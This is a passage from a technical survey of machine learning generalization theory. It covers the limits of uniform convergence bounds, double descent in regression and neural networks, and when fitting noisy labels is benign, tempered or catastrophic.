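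Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, which again gave an equally probable sample. The network misclassified every point in it, because the decision boundary was mostly in the right place but bent around each training point. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but full of tiny fluctuations. New examples rarely fall where the fluctuations are, but a uniform-convergence bound also has to cover samples whose points do.

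They also name two limits to their result. It does not rule out a uniform-convergence explanation for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay, although the puzzle is mainly about networks that generalize without it. It also covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error and true error can differ in either direction.

The second limit matters because a guarantee needs to exclude functions with low training error and high true error. The bad case in the proof is the reverse, a good classifier that does badly on a sample it was not trained on. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, gave a similar proof for linear regression and called this "not a particularly concerning failure mode". A one-sided bound exists in the linear example, because nearly every classifier that training returns has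 a true error below ε. But proving this already proves that the method generalizes, so the bound adds nothing. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques all control the two-sided difference and are hard to make one-sided. They show that their result applies even to PAC-Bayesian bounds, which concern networks with randomized weights and are usually stated in one-sided form.

### Noisy labels put a floor under the gap

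A simpler argument applies whenever a network interpolates noisy data. Suppose that a random 10% of the labels in a two-category problem are wrong, in both the training data and new data. No function can have a true error below 0.1. A network that fits every training label has a training error of 0, so the gap between the two is at least 0.1, however many examples it was trained on. In general, if the lowest possible true error is q and the training error is 0, the gap is at least q.

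So for an interpolating network on noisy data, no correct bound can show that the gap vanishes with enough data. A correct bound can fall only as far as q, and to get there it can't have the loose constants that learning theorists usually tolerate. With 10% noise, a bound five times too high would settle at 0.5, the error of a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues cite a bound of a suitable form in which the constant was 200,000, multiplied by the cube of log n. They also quote a 2019 talk in which Mikhail Belkin said there were no sufficiently tight uniform bounds "and no reason they should exist."

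This argument is weak on clean data, where q is close to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example has no label noise, so it shows that uniform convergence can fail on clean data too.

### Bounding a blurred copy of the network

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, proposed applying uniform convergence to a surrogate, a predictor that behaves much like the learned one but depends less on the exact training sample. If h is the learned predictor and Q the surrogate, then

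gap of h = (true error of h − true error of Q) + gap of Q + (training error of Q − training error of h).

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. The surrogate may make some training errors that h does not, but this is worthwhile if its generalization gap is much easier to bound.

They illustrate the method with a deliberately flawed learner. The inputs are strings of 1,000 bits, and the label depends on whether most of the bits are ones. The learner returns the correct rule, except that it mislabels every string made by flipping all the bits of a training string. With 1,000 training strings, the flaw affects at most 1,000 of the 2^1000 possible inputs, so the true error is practically zero. But the flipped strings form an equally probable sample on which the learner is always wrong, so uniform convergence fails as it did in the linear example.

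The surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training string with random bits each time it classifies an input. Its flaw therefore changes position and seldom falls on the opposite of the original string. The formula that Negrea and colleagues prove bounds the learner's gap at about 0.05 when 20 of the 1,000 bits are replaced, and below 0.002 when 25 are replaced.

Negrea and colleagues warn that the method can become circular. If the surrogate keeps no information about the sample, it has no gap on average, and the equation reduces to the gap of h equaling itself. A useful surrogate must discard some of that information but not all of it, since one that discards nothing is the original predictor. They could find a useful one in the example because they knew exactly where the flaw was. In noisy linear regression, they used a predictor fitted to the same inputs with the noise removed from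 the labels. Uniform convergence then doesn't explain the error due to the noise, which they had to bound by other means.

### Counting only small-norm predictors that fit the data

Zhou and colleagues looked for a form of uniform convergence that would apply to the learned predictor itself. They studied a linear regression problem in which a few features carry the signal and a huge number of junk features have tiny random values. The learner picks the smallest-norm weights that fit every noisy training output exactly. The junk features absorb the noise and hardly affect new predictions. As the data grow, the expected squared error on new examples approaches the lowest possible value, the noise variance σ², so this is a case of benign overfitting.

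Ordinary uniform convergence fails here. If we reverse the sign of every junk feature in the sample, the predictor adds the noise with the wrong sign, and its squared error on the altered sample is about 4σ². Its true error is about σ², so even the tightest two-sided bound is at least 3σ². A bound that covers all weights up to the learned norm is even looser and grows without limit.

Zhou and colleagues therefore counted only the predictors that fit the sample exactly. Among those whose norm is at most α times the smallest possible, the largest expected squared error approaches α²σ². For the smallest-norm predictor this limit is exactly σ², as the argument from label noise requires, and a norm 10% above the minimum raises the error by at most 21%. The result depends on both the small norm and the perfect fit. Because this class of predictors changes with the sample, the impossibility theorem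 does not cover it. Learning theorists have used the same approach since the 1980s for problems without noise.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression in general, provided that the inputs have a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If B is at least the norm of the true weights, then with high probability every predictor that fits the data and has a norm of at most B satisfies

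expected squared error ≤ (1 + a small term) × B² × (average squared length of an input) / n.

Fitting more noisy examples requires larger weights, so B² has to grow in proportion to n, and the bound then settles near σ². Growing norms are therefore not always a problem. The problem on MNIST was that the bounds rose while the error fell.

Koehler and colleagues saw no reason why such a bound should hold only for Gaussian data, but left the wider case open. Their theorem partly answers a complaint by Sterkenburg and colleagues that explanations based on small norms lack a theorem connecting the norm to good generalization. It makes that connection for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, a setting very different from deep networks trained on photographs.

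A classifier with a small norm can also predict badly. Reversing the signal weights in Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier, while leaving the noise weights alone, does not change its norm. Training examples then score about −4 + 32 = 28, so the training error is still zero, but new examples score about −4, so the classifier gets nearly all of them wrong. A bound that covers every perfectly fitting classifier up to this norm must therefore be vacuous. The reversed classifier has smaller margins, 28 instead of 36, so a bound that also used the margins might exclude it if the bound's constants were precise enough. Researchers are still sharpening margin bounds even for linear classifiers. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proved the first asymptotically tight one.

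### Which learning methods allow tight bounds?

In a large comparison published in 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues found that almost all existing bounds were vacuous for deep networks on current tasks, meaning they were too loose to predict a network's error. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a thesis, they also found that many of the quantities used in bounds were negatively correlated with generalization, so bounds based on those quantities could not rank networks correctly either.

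Part of the reason is that researchers wanted the bounds to apply too widely. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning method and every distribution. They proved that no valid bound is uniformly tight in the overparameterized setting, which roughly means that the hypothesis class is too rich for the sample size. They advise anyone who proposes a bound to state the distributions or learning methods for which it is meant to be tight.

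Even a bound tailored to a specific learning algorithm can fail to be tight. In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that prefers a particular set of functions and picks one of them whenever one fits the data. Suppose any two functions in the set disagree on about half of all inputs. Each training example then eliminates about half of the remaining wrong functions. If the set contains about 2ⁿ functions, n examples leave roughly one wrong function alongside the right one. The learner's true error is 0 if it picks the right function and about 0.5 if it picks the wrong one, and the sample can't distinguish the two cases. Gastpar and colleagues prove that any estimate of the true error based on the sample will be off by about 0.25 or more at least 16% of the time.

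A similar result holds for any class with a large enough VC dimension d, but only for samples of at most √d/10 examples. For a VC dimension of one million, that is 100 examples, far fewer than anyone would use to train such a network. Sample sizes between √d and d remain an open question. The proofs also use sets of functions chosen to be hard, and a network's preferences on photographs may be quite different.

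Gastpar and colleagues show that tight bounds do exist for methods whose loss is sufficiently stable, meaning that it changes little when several training examples are removed. This condition is weaker than the uniform stability that the random-label experiments ruled out, because it only has to hold for a given collection of distributions. It is still hard to prove for a real network. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) notes that researchers often measure stability through changes in the weights, and that the resulting bounds can be vacuous for the high-capacity, interpolating networks they were meant to explain.

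## Why can test error fall again once a model is large enough to fit its data perfectly?

The textbook U-shaped curve ends at about the point where a model becomes able to fit its training data exactly. In 2014, Neyshabur and colleagues had already trained networks past that point and found that test error kept falling as they added hidden units. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues combined both patterns in one curve, which they named double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as in the textbook curve. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model first fits every training example. Beyond the threshold, training error stays at zero while test error falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

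### Smoother functions in larger classes

The clearest example in Belkin and colleagues used random features, which are fixed, randomly chosen functions of an image's pixels. Training adjusts only the weight given to each feature. With 10,000 MNIST digits, test error peaked at 10,000 features, the threshold for fitting the training data perfectly, and the model was useless as a classifier there. Past the threshold, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest norm. Adding more features brought test error below its lowest value before the peak. The norm of the weights was also largest at the threshold and shrank afterwards.

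They explain the second descent by this shrinking norm. A larger class contains more functions that fit the data, including smoother ones, which a learner that prefers small norms can find. For example, when they fitted ten points with 4,000 random features instead of 40, the norm was about 159 instead of 695, and the curve was visibly smoother.

Neural networks with one hidden layer behaved similarly. When they were trained on 4,000 images of digits in ten categories, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of image and category. A network needs only about 50 hidden units to have that many parameters. Small networks were hard to train reliably, so below this size Belkin and colleagues started each network from the weights of a smaller one. Without this step the results varied more, but the double descent was still visible.

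### Varying model size, training time and sample size

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same curve in modern networks. They defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with near-zero training error. They conjectured that increasing this complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, but may raise test error when it is about equal to that number. They varied model size, training time and sample size in turn, because each affects how the complexity compares with the number of examples.

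"Deep Double Descent" tested the effect of model size by training versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, from very narrow ones up to the usual width. Each network trained for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 images, 15% of which had wrong labels. Test error peaked at about the width where the network could first fit the noisy labels, then fell. Without added label noise, test error on CIFAR-10 only plateaued, but on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, it still peaked.

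Longer training can also take a network across the threshold. With 20% label noise, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again. In networks of intermediate size, which could barely fit the data, test error only fell and then rose, so stopping early was best for them. Arpit and colleagues had earlier seen the same fall and rise in their experiments on memorization.

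Increasing the sample size moves the threshold towards larger models, so a model that was well past it may end up near the peak in test error. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models, some model sizes did worse with 18,000 examples than with 4,000. For image classifiers near the threshold, four times as much data brought no improvement.

The peak also moved when Nakkiran and colleagues added label noise or used data augmentation, although neither changes the architecture. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not depend on the true labels or the training procedure, so they cannot predict where the peak will be. Effective model complexity depends on both, but their conjecture based on it is still imprecise. They could not say how far from the threshold a model must be for the conjecture to apply, or what determines the width of the region where a larger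 model may do worse.

### Why the error peaks in linear regression

The peak is easiest to understand in linear regression, for which Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived an exact formula. The input features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The learner fits p weights to n examples by least squares, and takes the smallest-norm solution if several fit perfectly. If the p features include every feature that affects the output, the noise in the training data adds the following to the expected squared error on new inputs:

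- σ² · p/(n − p − 1) when p is at most n − 2;
- σ² · n/(p − n − 1) when p is at least n + 2.

Between these ranges the expected error is infinite. The table gives the values for 100 examples.

| Features (p) | Error added by noise, in units of σ² | Share of the signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Nakkiran (2019) explains in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* why noise raises test error so much near the threshold. When there are almost as many examples as features, a new example lies mostly in directions that earlier examples already cover. Only a small part of it is new, so fitting its noise requires a very large weight on that part.

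Suppose the correct output is always 0, and two examples have the features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Their recorded outputs are 0 and, wrongly, 1. A linear model fits both only with the weights 0 and 10. Now add a third feature, with the value 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. Many sets of weights now fit both examples, and the smallest is roughly 0, 0.1 and 1. The expected squared error on new inputs equals the sum of the squared weights, so it falls from 100 to about 1. The larger model still fits the wrong output exactly, but with much smaller weights.

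Gradient descent can keep the weights small without an explicit penalty on their size. Lafon and Thomas (2021) prove in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* that on this problem it converges to the smallest-norm solution if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps.

The last column of the table is the bias term, 1 − n/p, which measures the error that would remain without noise. It is zero while there are fewer features than examples, then rises towards 1 as features are added. A hundred examples determine how the output changes along only 100 directions, and the smallest-norm solution's predictions stay constant along the rest. The rise in bias can outweigh the fall in the noise term. If the signal's variance is 25 times the noise variance, the total added error rises from about 13 σ² at 110 features to about 23 σ² at 1,000.

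The total error usually keeps falling only if the extra features capture some of the signal that smaller models miss. Belkin, Hsu and Xu study this case with 40 examples and a signal that is spread over 100 features and again has 25 times the variance of the noise. If the learner adds features in random order, the best model with fewer features than examples has no features, so it always predicts 0, with an expected squared error of 1.04. The model with all 100 features has an error of 0.67. But if the learner knows which features matter most and adds those first, about 14 features can bring the error down to 0.12. The second descent therefore makes large models useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which features to choose.

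The same formula shows how more data can increase test error. Nakkiran's example has 1,000 features, a signal with variance 1 and noise with variance 0.01. The error beyond the unavoidable noise is about 0.19 with 900 examples, about 1.1 with 990 (worse than always predicting 0), and 0.01 with 2,000.

### An old curve that good practice usually hides

Belkin and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers might have overlooked double descent because observing it requires models of widely varying size and no regularization. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), Loog, Viering and colleagues replied that several had seen it. Vallet and others demonstrated it in 1989 on artificial data by varying the number of examples, and Opper and others proved a version of it in 1990. In 2000 Robert Duin published similar curves for real data with a growing number of features. Loog and colleagues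 also note that linear support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible margin, showed no peak in some of this early work. The peak therefore depends on how the learning method selects a function as well as on the number of parameters.

Regularization can also remove the peak. Belkin, Hsu and Xu cite a proof by Hastie and others that linear regression loses its double-descent shape when the penalty on large weights is set optimally. In the example with two inputs, such a penalty would let the learner avoid the weight of 10 by leaving a small error on the wrong output. Early stopping has a similar effect on neural networks. Nakkiran and colleagues found that stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak, although it remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100 without label noise. When they stopped training this way, they never saw more data increase test error.

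Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent has little practical relevance because it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. They suggest that ordinary regularization may explain its absence. Language models may also be too small to fit their training data perfectly, judging by the storage limits that Morris and colleagues measured.

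These objections make the peak less important, but they do not bring back the classical warning against large models as a general rule. With an optimal penalty, the error falls steadily as the learner adds features to the regression model in random order. But a small model can still be the best choice if the learner adds the most useful features first, as in the example with 14 features.

### Does a larger parameter count mean a more complex model?

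The U-shaped curve may still hold if the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. Belkin and colleagues reported double descent in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Up to the threshold, they increased complexity by letting a single tree have more leaves. Beyond it, they kept the trees at full size and averaged more of them. Averaging makes predictions smoother and less dependent on the quirks of any one tree, so a forest of twenty trees may not be more complex than one tree in the classical sense.

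*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) addresses this problem by measuring how many parameters a model effectively uses. When the test error of non-neural methods is plotted against that number, the second descent disappears and the error follows the familiar U-shaped curve.

The regression table shows why this is plausible. With 1,000 features, noise adds 0.11 σ² to the error, almost exactly what it adds with 10. With 200 features, it adds about as much as with 50. By this standard, models become simpler again after the threshold. They still differ from the small models in other respects, since a model with 1,000 features spreads its weight over all of them, while one with 10 gives the rest no weight.

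Wilson makes a related argument about neural networks based on effective dimensionality. This is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data constrain, meaning that moving the weights in those directions would noticeably increase the loss. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 and in a linear model, effective dimensionality rose up to the threshold and then fell along with the test error. Wilson argues that solutions whose loss changes little when their weights change take up a larger share of weight space in larger models, so training finds them more easily.

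Effective dimensionality only partly replaces the parameter count. During the first descent it rises while test error falls, so it follows test error only among models that already fit the data. It also depends on the trained weights, so a developer can't use it to choose a model's size before training. Wilson acknowledges that rescaling the weights changes the measure even when the model still computes the same function.

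### How much of the peak comes from relying on one network?

If noise causes the peak by making each fitted model erratic, averaging many models should reduce it. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested this idea using the theory of data compression, in which a good predictor is one that gives high probability to what actually happens. They proved an upper bound on the loss of a single fitted network that is the sum of four terms:

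- a term for the mismatch between the true distribution and the model class;
- the unavoidable cost of not knowing which member of the class is correct;
- the cost of starting from a less than ideal prior, a weighting of the possible networks chosen before seeing the data;
- the extra cost of relying on one best-fitting network instead of averaging over all networks in proportion to their plausibility.

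They suspected that the last term produces most of the peak. To check, they trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. The best possible prediction then gives every category a probability of one tenth, for a loss of 2.303. The mismatch term is zero because every network in the class can make this prediction. Near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.659, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. An average over networks sampled with a prior and added noise had a loss of 2.303 and showed no peak.

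The sampled networks were also trained differently, so this comparison changes two things at once. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged 16 ordinarily trained networks, the peak on random labels shrank but did not disappear. With 20% label noise, averaging 32 or more networks removed the peak in classification error. Overconfident single networks evidently account for much of the peak, but the experiments do not show that the fourth term dominates in general. Cheng and Spiegel did not calculate the terms of their bound for real networks, and their sampling only approximates the ideal average.

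### When the second descent ends higher than the first

Diffusion models show that a second descent does not always make large models better. They generate images by removing noise, which they learn to do by predicting the noise added to training images. This is a regression problem, so one might expect ordinary double descent.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small photographs of faces, and analysed a simpler random-features model mathematically. They paired each of the n training images with m fixed samples of noise. In the random-features model, the test loss starts to rise when the number of features reaches about n, but peaks only at about nm. It then falls again, but levels off above its first minimum. The networks trained on faces showed the same pattern.

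Urfin and colleagues traced the cause by splitting the error into variance, which comes from differences between training samples, and bias, the error of the average prediction. Past the peak, the variance falls, as in ordinary regression, but the bias ends up high. The function that best fits many noisy versions of each training image is one that turns noisy inputs back into those images. The preference for smooth solutions still operates, but here it leads the model towards memorizing its images rather than learning what faces look like in general. With only one noisy version per image, the problem becomes ordinary regression and the second descent is beneficial again, but the harm is already visible with two versions.

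In practice, training adds fresh noise every time it returns to an image, so a model can see about 2,000 versions of each one. This moves the peak in test loss to enormous model sizes, and Urfin and colleagues conclude that real diffusion models are usually below that size, where test loss still rises as models grow. Large models can still be the best choice if training stops early enough. When the researchers stopped training each network at its lowest test loss, the loss fell steadily with size, and large networks beat every smaller one that had trained to the end. A separate measure of image quality still showed double descent, possibly because they had chosen the stopping point by test loss rather than image quality.

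## When does fitting noise do no harm?

In the regression table for double descent, the model with 1,000 features fitted 100 noisy examples exactly, and the noise added only 0.11σ² to its error. But the model also lost 90% of the signal. Overfitting is benign only when both the error from noise and the loss of signal are small, so that a model that fits the noise still predicts almost as well as the best possible one. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens for linear models in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. It depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions.

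### Strong directions, weak directions and two effective ranks

Bartlett and colleagues study the minimum-norm interpolator, the smallest weight vector that fits every training example exactly. Its weights are Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of the matrix X are the n training inputs and y lists their outputs. They assume that the correct output is a linear function of the input and that the recorded outputs contain noise of variance σ². Excess error is the expected squared error on a new input minus that of the best linear predictor.

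Inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. We can rotate the coordinate axes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated. The variances along the new axes, from largest to smallest, are the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the covariance matrix, and the whole list is its spectrum. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the k strongest:

r_k = (sum of λᵢ over i > k) / λ_{k+1}

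R_k = (sum of λᵢ over i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² over i > k).

Both ranks are counts of the remaining directions, adjusted for how unevenly the variance is spread among them. If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal m. If one has far more variance than all the others together, both are close to 1.

The split index k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least b·n, where b is a constant greater than 1 whose value the theorem leaves open. The first k* directions count as strong and the rest as weak. Up to constant factors, the theorem gives

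excess error ≈ σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*}) + bias.

The first term in the brackets is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The second is the error from the noise that the weak directions absorb. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so noise is harmless only if k* is much smaller than n and R_{k*} is much larger than n. Their bound on the bias, the error without noise, is small if the variances of all directions add up to much less than n times the largest variance.

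### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 training examples, and the inputs have five strong directions with variance 1 and 10,000 weak directions with variance 0.001. Only the strong directions affect the correct output. With no directions removed, r₀ is 15, and with four removed, r₄ is 11, both well below 100. With all five strong directions removed, r₅ is 10,000, so k* is 5 for any b up to 100. R₅ is also 10,000. The noise therefore adds about 5/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.06 times its variance to the error.

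*Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues, 2025) explains that the strong directions can pick up only the part of the noise that lies in k of the n available dimensions, which is a fraction k/n of its energy. The weak directions absorb the rest, which is spread thinly across all of them.

This layer hardly changes the prediction for a new input. Each training example has its own random pattern of values in the weak directions, with a squared length of about 10. To change the prediction for one example by σ, the learner can add σ/10 times that example's pattern to the weights. The patterns of two different inputs are nearly at right angles, with a dot product of around 0.1, so the same correction changes the prediction for another input by only about 0.01σ. Together, 100 such corrections with random signs shift a new input's prediction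 by about 0.1σ, which adds 0.01σ² to the squared error. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier memorized its training examples in the same way.

The weak directions also affect the signal. According to Tsigler and colleagues, they act on the strong directions like a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) whose strength equals the total variance of the weak directions. That total is 10 here, so the learner shrinks the weights in the strong directions by a factor of about 100/110. If the signal has 25 times the variance of the noise, this shrinkage adds about 0.21σ² to the error, more than the noise adds. If each weak direction had variance 0.0001 instead, the error from shrinkage would fall below 0.003σ² and the noise terms would stay the same. The learner loses almost all of any signal in the weak directions.

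### Spectra that make overfitting harmful

Removing the five strong directions leaves 10,000 equal ones. The noise then adds only 0.01σ², but the learner loses 99% of the signal because it must find it among 10,000 directions with 100 examples. If the strong directions stay and the number of weak ones is cut to 100, the learner keeps the signal but the noise does harm. The effective rank r₅ is only 100, too low for the theorem's condition, and the model is just past the interpolation threshold, where double descent peaks.

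Having many weak directions isn't enough if their variances fall too quickly. Let the i-th direction have variance 1/i², again with about 10,000 directions. The variances after the k-th add up to roughly 1/k, and the largest of them is about 1/k², so r_k is roughly k and reaches b·n only when k is greater than n. No usable split exists, so the excess error is at least a fixed fraction of σ² however many examples there are.

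With a fixed spectrum in infinitely many dimensions, overfitting is benign for very few rates of decay in the variances. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances proportional to 1/(i^α · (ln(i+1))^β) and prove that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. The variances then shrink just fast enough to have a finite sum. Even then, the improvement can be very slow. With β = 2, both noise terms shrink roughly as 1/ln n, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves them.

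Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, n. The original variances can then fall exponentially from one direction to the next, as long as every direction also receives the same small amount of extra variance. The total extra variance must be small compared with n but not exponentially small, or too many of the original directions would count as strong.

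The learner follows the same minimum-norm rule in all these cases, and only the data decide whether overfitting is benign.

### When no linear function is correct

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem applies only when the average output is a linear function of the input. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, calls this condition "the exception rather than the rule in practice" and shows that when it fails, the minimum-norm interpolator generally converges to the wrong predictor.

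Suppose the strong directions leave an error of e on a training example whose weak part has squared length L. Correcting that error with the weak directions adds about e²/L to the squared norm of the weights. A learner that minimizes the norm therefore chooses its weights in the strong directions to minimize the sum of e²/L over the training examples, which gives more influence to examples with short weak parts. This does no lasting harm if the correct function is linear, because the correct weights are best under any such weighting. Otherwise, the best weights depend on the weighting.

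In Shamir's example, the one strong feature x is spread evenly between −a and a, and the output is exactly eˣ, with no noise. The squared length of each input's weak part is also about eˣ. For a = 1, the best line through the origin has a slope of about 1.10 and an expected squared error of 1.41. The learned slope instead converges to 0. The interpolator uses the weak directions to fit the part of the curve that a line cannot. It fits every training output, but its prediction for almost any new input is close to 0, and its expected squared error is about 1.81.

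Shamir gives a more general reason to expect fitting noise to do harm in regression. A predictor that fits all the data exactly has zero training loss under many different loss functions, but the best prediction depends on the loss. For example, it is the mean output under squared error and the median under absolute error. When the noise is skewed, the mean and median differ, so the same interpolator cannot be optimal for both losses.

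Classification tolerates fitted noise better than regression does, because only the sign of the prediction matters. Shamir studies widest-margin linear classifiers on problems where a linear rule would be perfect if some labels had not been flipped at random. Overfitting is benign at some positive rate of flipped labels for almost any distribution of the strong features, and at any rate below one half for more symmetric distributions.

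Tsigler and colleagues study two clusters of inputs centred at μ and −μ, where a random share of the training labels are wrong. They fit the labels, coded as +1 and −1, with ridge regression. If μ is small, noise dominates and there is no useful guarantee. As μ grows, the classifier comes closer to the best linear rule, at least in the strong directions. When μ is very large, their error bound for wrong labels no longer depends on μ, and overfitting is benign under the same conditions on the spectrum as in regression. The learned weights may look very different from those learned with clean labels, because a component unrelated to μ dominates them, but the error bound changes little. They have not proved a matching lower bound for wrong labels, so the true error could behave better than their upper bound suggests.

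### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The theory so far mostly lets the number of dimensions grow along with the number of examples. A photograph, however, has the same number of pixels however many photographs one collects. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore keep the problem fixed and ask what happens to the error as the training set grows without limit. They distinguish three outcomes:

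- In benign overfitting, the error approaches the lowest possible value.
- In tempered overfitting, it settles above that value, but stays finite in regression and better than guessing in classification.
- In catastrophic overfitting, it grows without limit in regression, or reaches the level of random guessing in classification.

The nearest-neighbour rule is a simple case of tempered overfitting. It gives a new input the label of the closest training example. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, it copies a wrong label about 10% of the time, even with unlimited data.

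Mallinar and colleagues derive all three outcomes for kernel regression. This is linear regression on a large, often infinite, set of features fixed in advance by a similarity function called a kernel. If the kernel's i-th eigenvalue is i^−α with α greater than 1, the expected squared error settles at ασ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. A spectrum of 1/i² therefore gives twice the error that the noise alone makes unavoidable. If the eigenvalues fall much faster than any power of i, as they do for the common Gaussian kernel, overfitting is catastrophic. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed closely with it.

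The Laplace kernel and a kernel that describes the training of very wide networks both have α = (d+1)/d on d-dimensional data. Their excess error is then σ²/d, which is a tenth of the noise variance when d is 10. Overfitting does less harm as d grows, but it still does some at any fixed d. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel that overfits benignly in a fixed number of dimensions without a regularization penalty.

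They found the same pattern in trained networks. They divided CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles, flipped some of the training labels, and trained a wide ResNet until it fitted every label. The flipped labels raised test error, and the harm did not disappear as the training set grew. Across their classification experiments, test error rose by roughly one percentage point for each extra percentage point of flipped labels, much as it would for the nearest-neighbour rule. A three-layer network could not even learn to output 1 for every point on a sphere when a small share of the training labels were wrong.

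Networks were trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in photographs of house numbers, with many of the labels flipped. As the data grew, test error approached zero if training stopped at the best moment, but not if it continued until the networks fitted every label. This fits Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks learn patterns before they memorize noise. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of at most moderate size and leave open whether networks overfit benignly on other tasks.

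*Deep lifts* (2026), a paper on neural networks found without a clever training method, offers some theoretical support. It considers regression in which an adversary alters a share ε of the training labels. For networks that fit all the labels, including the altered ones, the error guarantee levels off at an amount proportional to ε instead of falling to zero.

### Results for nonlinear networks and transformers

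Very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, but Bartlett and colleagues warn that their theorem does not apply even to them, because the features of these networks are not built from independent components. This kind of assumption can determine whether overfitting is benign. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when an interpolator minimizes a norm other than the usual one, such as the sum of absolute weights, overfitting can be benign with Gaussian inputs and not with others, or the reverse.

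Several papers prove that overfitting can be benign in small pieces of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens and weights them using a mechanism called attention. *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang and colleagues, 2024) studies a single attention unit on data in which some tokens carry the signal, others are noise, and some labels are wrong. Under suitable conditions, the unit fits all the labels after two steps of gradient descent and still predicts almost optimally on new data. Overfitting is benign only if the signal tokens are large enough relative to the noise tokens.

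A signal that is too strong can also prevent overfitting. In the simulations in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024), attention with 5,000 dimensions and relatively large noise fitted the wrong labels by selecting irrelevant tokens, and test accuracy was 0.87. With 2,000 dimensions and a better balance of signal and noise, it fitted the wrong labels but still reached a test accuracy of 1.0. With 1,000 dimensions and a large signal, it did not fit them. Benign overfitting occurs between these extremes, when the noise is strong enough to be memorized but too weak to interfere with new predictions.

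### Noise that is harmless on one distribution can do harm on another

The noise stored in the weak directions does no harm because new inputs, like the training inputs, vary little in those directions. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, ask what happens when this changes. Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the correct output for each input does not. Suppose that it multiplies the variance of every strong direction by s and that of every weak direction by w. Up to constant factors, the noise then contributes

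σ² · (s · k*/n + w · n/R_{k*}).

In the worked example, setting w to 100 gives each weak direction a variance of 0.1, still only a tenth of a strong direction's. But the noise's contribution rises from 0.06σ² to 0.05σ² + σ² = 1.05σ², about 17 times as much. The trained weights and their performance on the training distribution are unchanged, so no test on fresh draws from that distribution would have revealed the difference.

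More weak directions give better protection. With a million of them and the same total variance, the second term would rise only from 0.0001σ² to 0.01σ². Extra weak directions do not protect against larger variation in the strong directions, where the added error depends only on k*/n.

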